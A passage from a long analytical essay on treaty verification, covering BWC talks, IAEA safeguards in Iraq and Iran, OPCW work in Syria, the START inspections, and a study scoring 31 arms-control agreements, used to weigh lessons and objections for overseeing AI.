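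Deterrence also depends on L, how much a violator loses if caught. Better inspections would not have raised L for the Soviet Union. Britain and the United States had strong evidence of its violations from 1989 but imposed no public penalty, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev.

Weak inspections could also be falsely reassuring. Suppose governments think there is a 30% chance that a state is cheating, and an inspection would catch a cheat 20% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that the state is cheating falls only to

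(0.3 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 26%.

If governments treated an inspection that found nothing as proof of innocence, they might watch the inspected state less closely than before. That risk is a good reason to be frank about what inspectors can miss, but it does little to justify having no inspections.

The US rejection ended the negotiations, but the draft might have failed anyway. In early 2001 governments still disagreed about export controls and how much inspectors should be allowed to see during visits.

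### The talks of 2025 and 2026

Verification stayed off the agenda for about two decades. In 2022 the members set up a working group to consider ways to strengthen the convention, including verification. The group can make a recommendation only if no member objects.

In September 2025, President Trump unexpectedly promised at the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urges governments to use the political opening instead of analysing the details. Few details were available, and The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* notes that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. AI might help to spot inconsistencies in thousands of pages of reports, but it cannot show what is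 happening inside an undeclared laboratory.

Progress since then has been slow. In December 2025 a procedural dispute with Russia kept the members' annual meeting from discussing anything of substance, and none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke gave Russia's position explicit support, according to CBW Events.

By the end of August 2026, the working group had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of its draft report. The chair, Brazil's Frederico Meyer, told delegates that AI had recently helped design viruses not previously seen in nature. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and equipment.

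The remaining 6.5% included some of the hardest questions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over export controls, which also divided governments in 2001. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to remain free to refuse exports that could help a weapons programme. In August, less than a year after Trump's speech, the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification. Iran and Russia had also objected at recent sessions.

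The draft would set up another group, open to all members, to discuss what verification might involve, but it would not create an inspectorate. The group would meet for 20 days a year at an initial estimated cost of $600,000, about 30% of the convention's annual budget of around $2 million. Even a small inspectorate would need far more money than the members now provide.

The working group's last session was scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about reaching agreement but warned in August that without it "the whole process risks imploding". If the members agree, a conference in 2027 can approve the new group. Guthrie hopes substantive negotiations will follow the next such conference, in 2032.

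## Nuclear and chemical inspections, and what Iraq hid

The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons give international inspectors a legal right to visit, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks compliance with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and spends roughly €150 million a year on this work, dozens of times the biological convention's whole budget. Some people have proposed an "IAEA for AI". But IAEA inspectors visited Iraq for years without discovering that it was trying to build a nuclear bomb.

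### How inspectors check a nuclear declaration

The treaty recognises five nuclear powers. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the IAEA uses to check what a state declares. Each of these states gives the agency accounts of its nuclear material and the designs of the facilities that hold it. Iran, for example, has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

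Inspectors compare these accounts with the operator's records, count the items in storage and measure some of them. They also seal containers and leave cameras running, so they can tell at the next visit whether anyone has moved material. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If it loses the record, it has to measure the material again.

Nuclear accounting works like a bank's. The amount at the last count, plus what arrived, minus what left, should equal the amount there now, and any difference is "material unaccounted for". Inspectors can count fuel rods exactly, but a plant that handles powders and liquids almost always shows some difference, because material sticks in pipes and no measurement is perfect. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. A state could try to hide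 a theft within that error. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists other tricks, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another facility until the inspectors have left.

### How much material matters, and how soon

The agency measures risk in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium bomb.

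The agency also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into metal bomb parts, and its goals for detecting a diversion roughly follow those estimates.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
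| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The first goal may be too loose, because a state that diverted metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. But the estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out the time to assemble the bomb.

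According to *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection*, the agency may accept longer detection times in a state that it has concluded has declared everything. If that conclusion is wrong, the agency will also check the declared material too rarely.

### What a sample can catch

Inspectors rarely measure everything. Suppose a state declares 100 containers but has replaced the contents of 5 with something worthless. Inspectors pick 20 at random, and their instruments always recognise a fake. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(100, 20) possible samples, of which C(95, 20) contain only genuine containers, so the chance of finding at least one fake is

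P = 1 − C(95, 20) / C(100, 20) ≈ 1 − 0.32 = 0.68.

The inspectors would have to measure 45 containers to raise the chance of detection to 95%. If the state had faked only one container, a sample of 20 would catch it 20% of the time. Still, few governments would want to run a 68% risk of exposure, so a modest sample can be a strong deterrent.

Now suppose the state puts its secret material in five extra containers and leaves them off the list. All 100 declared containers are genuine, and the formula becomes

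P = 1 − C(100, 20) / C(100, 20) = 0.

The answer is still zero even if the inspectors measure all 100. More inspectors or better instruments make no difference unless the inspectors also look somewhere else. The search for missing transcripts at OpenAI had a similar weakness, because the investigators could check only against what the company supplied.

### Iraq's two nuclear programmes

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Most of the nuclear material it declared was reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Inspectors visited the parts of the site where Iraq had declared material about twice a year and found none missing. They again found none missing in November 1990, two months before the Gulf War, and they were right about the declared material.

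Meanwhile Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium by several methods. The most advanced used huge electromagnets to separate uranium-235 from heavier uranium atoms. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way and then abandoned the method as inefficient, so few people expected anyone to revive it. Iraq installed the magnets at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and started building a second plant at Ash Sharqat. Some of the secret research took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit.

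The rules at the time made concealment easier. A state normally had to submit a new facility's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully build most of an enrichment plant without telling anyone. Iraq also broke its safeguards agreement by processing undeclared uranium.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its weapons programmes and gave inspectors much wider powers. Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme. On their first inspection, in May, inspectors found suspicious equipment but did not establish what it was for. Then a defector described the magnets Iraq was using to enrich uranium, and the United States supplied intelligence on where Iraq was moving them. On 28 June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnets away from a site near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted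 to the enrichment programme on 7 July but claimed it was peaceful. In September inspectors found documents about bomb design in a Baghdad office building. When they refused to give the documents back, Iraqi forces held the inspectors in the car park for four days.

Iraq also planned to use the material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the inspected reactor fuel and make a single bomb within months. Wartime bombing ended this work, and the IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected. Routine inspectors would eventually have noticed the missing fuel, but possibly too late, because their visits were about six months apart.

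The inspections before 1991 did hinder Iraq. It could not take the fuel without risking discovery at the next visit, so it spent years and a great deal of money on a separate route to a bomb, and it still had no bomb when the war began. This is a good argument for level 4 checks on the six-level scale. Although these checks cannot find a hidden programme, they can force a cheat to build one, which takes longer and costs more than misusing what it has declared.

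Iraq also shows that inspectors with broad access can reach accurate conclusions. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American and British governments claimed that Iraq still had banned weapons, and invaded that month. Searches after the invasion confirmed the IAEA's finding.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA already had the right to request a "special inspection" outside declared locations, but a state could refuse and accept the consequences. In 1992 inspectors' samples contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

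In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their safeguards agreements. It requires a state to declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, relevant research, and every building on a nuclear site. The state must also report exports of specialised equipment and confirm imports on request. If one state reports selling equipment that another denies buying, the agency has a reason to investigate, even if neither has admitted wrongdoing.

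The protocol also lets inspectors into any building on a declared nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. Iraq could not have kept them out of the other buildings at Tuwaitha under these terms.

Inspectors can also take environmental samples in more places. They wipe surfaces with cloths that pick up microscopic particles, and a laboratory can tell from a single particle whether someone has enriched uranium and by how much. Removing every particle from a building is very difficult, so sampling can expose work that stopped years earlier.

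Even a secret programme may begin with declared material. The IAEA gives the example of a state that takes declared used fuel, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared facility and turns it into metal at an undeclared location. Inspectors could notice the first two steps even if they did not know about the third.

The protocol falls just short of level 5. If the agency wants samples from a place the state has not declared and the state is "unable" to provide access, the state need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency some other way. States can also restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets. Joining is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline, though more than 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

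### Iran since June 2025

Outsiders also exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. An Iranian opposition group revealed it publicly in 2002, and IAEA inspections then found violations, according to Wasil and colleagues. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again under the 2015 nuclear deal, but never ratified it. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. It also stopped giving the agency early notice of new facilities, a requirement that had replaced the 180-day rule after Iraq. The IAEA says it cannot credibly assure anyone that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities until the country applies the protocol.

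Ordinary safeguards continued, with inspections almost every day, until June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran signed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in September to restart inspections lasted until November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

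In early June 2026, inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In that reporting period, the agency had no access to ten other declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks had left undamaged. It did not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant in Isfahan was. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to an Isfahan tunnel complex where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

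Before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, and it had verified all but 8 kg. The stockpile would contain up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within one month. By mid-November 2026 it had been unable to check the stockpile for 17 months.

The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes a restricted IAEA report from 13 November, in which Iran ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances". Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

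Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. Military action has twice followed IAEA findings, so Iran's reluctance to admit inspectors is understandable. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. A government would keep inspectors out whether it feared giving its enemies a list of targets or was hiding a bomb programme, and it could give the same reason in either case.

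The agency cannot punish violations, but it can report them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) describes how the board repeatedly postponed reporting Iran to give it time to cooperate. The board referred Iran to the Council in September 2026, 15 months after finding it in violation, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

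### Chemical weapons and an unused right

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members must declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under OPCW supervision. They must also declare civilian plants that handle certain chemicals, and the OPCW inspects some of these plants each year.

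In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. No biological or AI agreement has produced anything comparable. But the confirmation covers only the weapons that members declared. The OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile in September 2017, and in March 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

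For suspicions of this kind, the convention provides "challenge inspections", which are level 5 on paper. Any member can request one anywhere in another member state, which gets as little as 12 hours' notice and cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority. However, the inspected state can take up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it into the site. With 12 hours' notice, that gives the state up to five days, which is long enough to remove documents or small quantities of chemicals but probably too short to remove a factory.

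In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW to confirm what the poison was rather than request one. An accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to show inspectors where to look. If they find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but less so if governments believe nobody will use it.

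### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American airstrikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 26 locations with chemical weapons, and by mid-2014 about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country for destruction.

Doubts about the list arose almost immediately. OPCW inspectors found traces of nerve agents that did not fit Syria's account. When they asked about these and other discrepancies, Syria repeatedly amended its declaration, often without resolving them. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Syria denied this, but if the investigators were right, it had kept some of its sarin programme or restarted it, and its declaration was false.

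The OPCW could therefore show that Syria's declaration was wrong without knowing where the missing weapons were. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but the suspension did not get inspectors into the undeclared sites.

Access improved after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, because the new government wanted to get rid of his weapons. In May 2026 inspectors visited several high-priority undeclared locations and found dozens of bombs and rockets, according to AP (2026). Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) reports that Syria's delegation to the OPCW counted 54 bombs of a type used in a 2017 attack and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used at Ghouta. Syrian teams had helped locate the sites, and the authorities had arrested 18 people connected with the programme.

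The new government has also given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents and let inspectors interview witnesses, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The search continues because the OPCW suspects that Syria has about 100 locations beyond the 26 that Assad's government declared.

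## The START treaties and a ranking of 31 agreements

The most intrusive checks in arms control come from three treaties under which the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's nuclear forces. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles. START I and New START limited each country's long-range missiles and bombers.

The table draws on the INF Treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987), NTI's *START I Treaty* and the US Department of Defense's summary of New START. The START I inspection figure comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

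| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1988–2019 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
| Limit for each side | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads |
| Yearly inspections by each side | 20, then 15, then 10, besides those of the opening inventory and the destruction of missiles | 28 at short notice | 18 |
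| Inspectors living at a missile factory | Yes | Yes | No |

### Satellites, roofs and factory gates

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that each country got most of the information it needed to check compliance from national technical means, meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors. Since the 1980s the treaties had also required the two sides to exchange data and allow inspections to confirm it.

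Because satellites mattered so much, the treaties barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or using concealment that impeded their checks. The INF Treaty also let a country request a better satellite view of a base for truck-mounted long-range missiles, up to six times a year for up to three years. The host then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and park the launchers outside, where they stayed until 12 hours after the request.

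However, satellites cannot see inside a factory. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, assembled a legal missile with a stage that looked from the outside like part of a banned one, so American inspectors lived there and watched the gates. No American plant had the same problem, but the Soviet Union was still allowed to monitor a former missile plant in Utah. Thirty Soviet inspectors moved there in June 1988 and checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

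The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped after 13 years, in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew in 2019. By the time of the alleged violation, neither side had the right to send inspectors, though nobody can tell whether they would have detected it.

### One missile under New START

Each new Russian missile had its own identification number. If it used solid fuel, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before it left the factory, so the United States had a chance to observe the departure by satellite. Russia also had to report when it installed the missile in a launcher, and the missile then counted as deployed. Twice a year, each side gave the other a complete database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases. Between these updates, they exchanged an average of five or six notifications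 a day, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank in Moscow.

American inspectors could make up to ten "Type One" visits a year to bases for missiles, submarines or bombers. They named the base only after arriving in Russia. Their hosts told them how many warheads each missile there carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them. A count of four on a missile declared to carry three would show that the declaration was false.

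Another eight "Type Two" inspections a year covered a wider range of declared facilities, as well as former ones that might have gone back into use. Russia had the same rights in the United States, and in 2011 each country used all 18 of its inspections, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

Checking one missile per visit may sound inadequate. Suppose Russia had 400 deployed missiles and secretly added two warheads to 100 of them, for 200 extra warheads. An inspector choosing at random would have a 25% chance of picking an overloaded missile. The chance that ten inspections would find at least one is

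1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

If Russia added only 20 warheads, on ten missiles, the chance of detection would fall to 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. The real chances would be somewhat lower because some Type One visits went to bomber bases and inspectors could not board submarines at sea. The method is much better at catching large violations than small ones, which suits its purpose, because American officials consider a treaty "effectively verifiable" if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

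New START's inspections were at level 4 on the six-level scale because they covered only sites that a country had declared at some point. Iraq had escaped inspectors by building enrichment plants at undeclared sites. Hiding long-range missiles this way would have been harder, since silos, submarines and bomber bases are large and slow to build. Satellites could search for them outside the declared sites, and inspectors could count the warheads that satellites couldn't see.

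### Whether New START checked less than START I

START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, so no one had to count the warheads on each one. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which gave a more accurate total but made inspections more important.

Both treaties counted fewer warheads on bombers than the bombers could carry. START I counted each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as carrying ten warheads, though it allowed each to carry up to 20. New START counted every nuclear-armed bomber as one warhead. A country could therefore report 1,550 warheads in full compliance with New START and have many more weapons ready for its bombers.

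The Heritage Foundation's *New START* called the new arrangements "Potemkin Village Verification". The foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the treaty had ended the permanent watch on mobile missile production and substantially reduced data exchanges and notifications. New START also required much less sharing of telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. The two sides exchanged telemetry on at most five launches a year, and the testing country chose which ones.

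The fall from 28 inspections to 18 is less serious than it looks. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which supports arms control, points out that one Type One visit covered work that had required two inspections under START I. Counted the old way, ten Type One and eight Type Two visits come to 28. Russia also had fewer sites left to inspect. Heritage's point about the factory is stronger, because inspectors at the gate could see a missile leave, while 48 hours' notice depends on Russia giving it.

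### How the inspections stopped

The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. The US State Department (2023) says that the United States had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June 2022 but that Russia refused an American inspection that August. In November Russia postponed a meeting of the commission that handled disputes, and in January 2023 the United States declared Russia in violation.

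On 28 February 2023 Russia formally suspended its part in the treaty, including data exchanges. The Russian International Affairs Council says the final straw was having to report where its bombers were while Ukraine was attacking their bases, apparently with the help of American intelligence. As with Iran's complaint about nuclear inspectors, the reason was plausible, but a cheating government could have given it too.

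The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response. Both sides indicated that they would keep to the limits. Just before the treaty expired, Chatham House's *The US and Russia's nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) found no evidence of large-scale breaches, but the US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) had said that the United States could not certify Russia's compliance. Russia had certainly broken the rules on inspections and data. Without inspections and Russian data, the United States could still count silos from space, but it had no direct way to count the warheads on a missile.

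This is weak evidence that a limit can work without inspections. The two countries had inspected each other for almost a decade under New START, on top of 15 years under START I, so they started with a good picture of each other's forces, though that picture becomes less accurate every year.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Axios reported that day that negotiators had discussed continuing to observe the limits, but neither president had agreed. The United States wanted a "modernized" treaty instead.

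The two countries still have their satellites, but New START's ban on interfering with them has ended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if someone blinds an early-warning satellite, analysts could now suspect that an attack is under way. A separate 1988 agreement requires the two countries to notify each other before launching long-range missiles, and it did not depend on New START.

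### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger checks?

Nuclear missiles and biological weapons can both kill enormous numbers of people, but only the missiles got inspectors. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, tested whether governments generally design stronger checks for more dangerous weapons. They scored 31 agreements from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, giving each a score from 0 to 100 based on six variables:

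- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0)
- how much access inspectors get (2.0)
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5)
- whether a third party or the members themselves inspect
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means.

The last two weights are lower, but the study does not give their values. The table shows the study's reported scores and what has happened to each agreement.

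| Agreement | Score | Members | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| START I | 58.69 | Two at signing | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 56.84 | Two | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Two at signing | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | Iran, six other states and the EU | The United States withdrew in 2018 |
| Open Skies, which allows observation flights over other members | 36.47 | Many | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
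| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Many | Still in force, after a huge Soviet violation |
| Antarctic Treaty, which bans military activity there | 17.35 | Many | Still in force |
| Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 | Many | Still in force |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than agreements on low-risk ones. Risk therefore seems to make some difference, but this gap is less than a third of the gap between START I and the Seabed Treaty. There are also large exceptions. Open Skies scored above the high-risk average, and the Biological Weapons Convention got about a third of START I's score.

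Wan and colleagues think political symmetry explains the scores better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union each had the motive and the power to demand strict checks from the other. The gate monitoring in Utah and Votkinsk fits this explanation well, because each side accepted foreign inspectors in return for sending its own. Treaties with many members tend to have weaker checks, even for equally dangerous weapons.

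This explanation is plausible, but none of the six variables measures symmetry, so the scores do not test it directly. The Iran deal also fits it poorly, because Iran accepted strict limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions, while the other parties did not open their own nuclear programmes. Pressure from stronger states may sometimes produce strict checks too.

How easily inspectors can count a weapon probably also matters. A missile stays the same size and has a number on it, while a laboratory can destroy its germs and regrow them. The Chemical Weapons Convention has slightly more members than the Biological Weapons Convention, so symmetry alone does not explain why governments agreed to inspections for chemical weapons but not for biological ones.

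*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) also found that the best predictor of a treaty's type of inspection was whether it had two members or many. This gives the first study some support but doesn't independently confirm it, because both teams worked with the same centre's data at the same event.

### How far to trust the score

That event was a two-day research sprint in April 2026 with about 60 participants. A ranking that began this way is a useful first attempt, but it should not settle an argument. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which runs the database, says the second version holds 128 agreements, so a different selection might change the averages. The study also does not define "high-risk" and "low-risk", which makes the 13.97-point gap hard to check.

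Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and different weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one treaty scores 0.9 out of 1 for access and 0.2 for independent inspectors, while another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the second treaty ranks higher, with 0.75 to the first's 0.55. If access counts four times as much as independence, the first ranks higher, with 0.76 to the second's 0.66. Wan and colleagues address this by letting readers adjust the weights in an online tool. They consider the link between danger and verification messy even with equal weights.

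The Antarctic Treaty raises a more basic doubt about the scoring. It lets observers from its main members freely enter any part of Antarctica, including all the stations, at any time. On paper that is level 5, which even New START did not reach, but the treaty scored only 17.35. This is probably partly because the scoring favors agreements with many separate mechanisms covering several phases of a weapon's life over a short treaty with one very strong right.

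The score also measures what an agreement provides for, whether or not governments use those provisions. New START would have scored the same in 2024, when neither side carried out inspections, as in 2011, when both used their full quota. A high score also doesn't show that an agreement lasted or that its members obeyed it. The five highest-scoring agreements in the table have all expired or lost the United States as a member, while the three lowest-scoring survive. Strict checks probably did not cause this. Rivals demand them because they distrust each other, and the same distrust can later end the agreement. The Seabed Treaty may need few checks because hardly anyone wants to put nuclear weapons on the seabed. A study of whether verification worked would have to look at each treaty's record, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) does for nuclear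 agreements.

Wan and colleagues also use their results to predict what kind of AI oversight is feasible. They expect frontier models to get reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events. They think deep access to systems and training data, or oversight throughout development and use, would be much harder to introduce and justify. This prediction is a judgement about AI politics, since all 31 agreements concern arms control. It is also in tension with their conclusion that access and automatic triggers matter most when a party is likely to cheat. If they are right on both points, AI developers will probably face triggered checks, but inspectors will lack the access they need to make full use of them.

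## Objections to comparing AI with weapons, and the replies

Wan and colleagues used treaties on missiles, biological weapons and the seabed to predict how governments will oversee AI. Many experts would reject the prediction because they think AI is too different from a weapon.

Critics of the comparison usually target the proposal for an "IAEA for AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI cited the agency's creation as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have also presented it as a model. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, describes how President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 to spread civilian nuclear technology as well as control it, and to draw public attention away from bombs. The agency opened in 1957, 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

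The Baruch Plan, a bolder proposal that the United States presented to the UN in 1946, had already failed. It would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in America's lead. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that researchers conclude from this that rivals in AI are unlikely to accept a scheme that freezes one country's advantage.

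### What the comparison is for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that their use of the comparison often doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike. Some works borrow concepts, such as deterrence. Others identify mistakes to avoid, or use the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments have considered equally ambitious ideas before.

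If differences between AI and nuclear weapons also count as lessons, as this defence holds, it is hard to think of one that would count against the comparison. Hatz also excluded works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations for AI, which probably removed some of the harshest critics. Her review shows how researchers use the comparison, but not whether their conclusions are right.

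Daley (2026) argues more narrowly in *Proving the Negative* that the analogy concerns method, not strategy. Arms control offers methods for working out what inspectors can observe, what else they will learn, and how much doubt governments will tolerate. It does not show that rivals in AI will want restraint. Some nuclear treaties depended on two sides that accepted rough equality and could destroy each other, a balance that may not exist in AI.

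By this standard, a failure in arms control is relevant to AI if it came from how people declare and check things, and less relevant if it came from the physics of uranium or the biology of anthrax. The Soviet Union left a weapons programme out of its reports, and inspectors in Iraq checked the material that Iraq had chosen to list. An AI company could also leave a system out of its reports, and its auditor could check only what the company had listed.

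### A technology with many uses

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is "not a weapon at all". Nuclear technology provides less than 10% of the world's energy, and its most important geopolitical use is the bomb, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. AI might help a country build weapons of mass destruction, but so would having more people with physics doctorates, which governments don't regulate like weapons.

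Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear inspectors have specific activities to check for, because a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. A model that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and it has no separate harmful mode that a treaty could ban. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, also sees a political problem, because limits on AI development would meet opposition from oncologists, farmers and software developers, whereas limits on nuclear weapons mainly affected weapons programmes.

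Röhrlich replies that the line between peaceful and military nuclear work was never so clear. Most proliferation crises involved a dispute over where that line lay, which governments settled through negotiation. Iran, for example, enriched uranium to 60% and called its programme peaceful.

One objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Biology is too, and governments still banned biological weapons, though they never agreed on inspections. The objection therefore makes the biological convention a closer match for AI than the nuclear treaty is, and a convention without inspections offers little reassurance.

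The comparison with doctorates is weak. Training one physicist takes years, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once for people it has never met. The essay also called it uncertain whether AI could help unskilled people make such weapons. Fifteen months later, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. The concern is therefore no longer easy to dismiss, although Anthropic's decision was a cautious judgement and does not prove that anyone has used a model this way.

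The objection does rule out inspecting all AI the way the IAEA tracks plutonium. A workable rule has to cover only a small number of models or activities.

### Chips are not uranium

AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from each chip. If free models slightly behind the best are good enough for most purposes, restricting the best chips achieves even less.

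Klyman and Piliero also reject the nuclear model but accept that advanced chips are a finite physical input. They say the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power.

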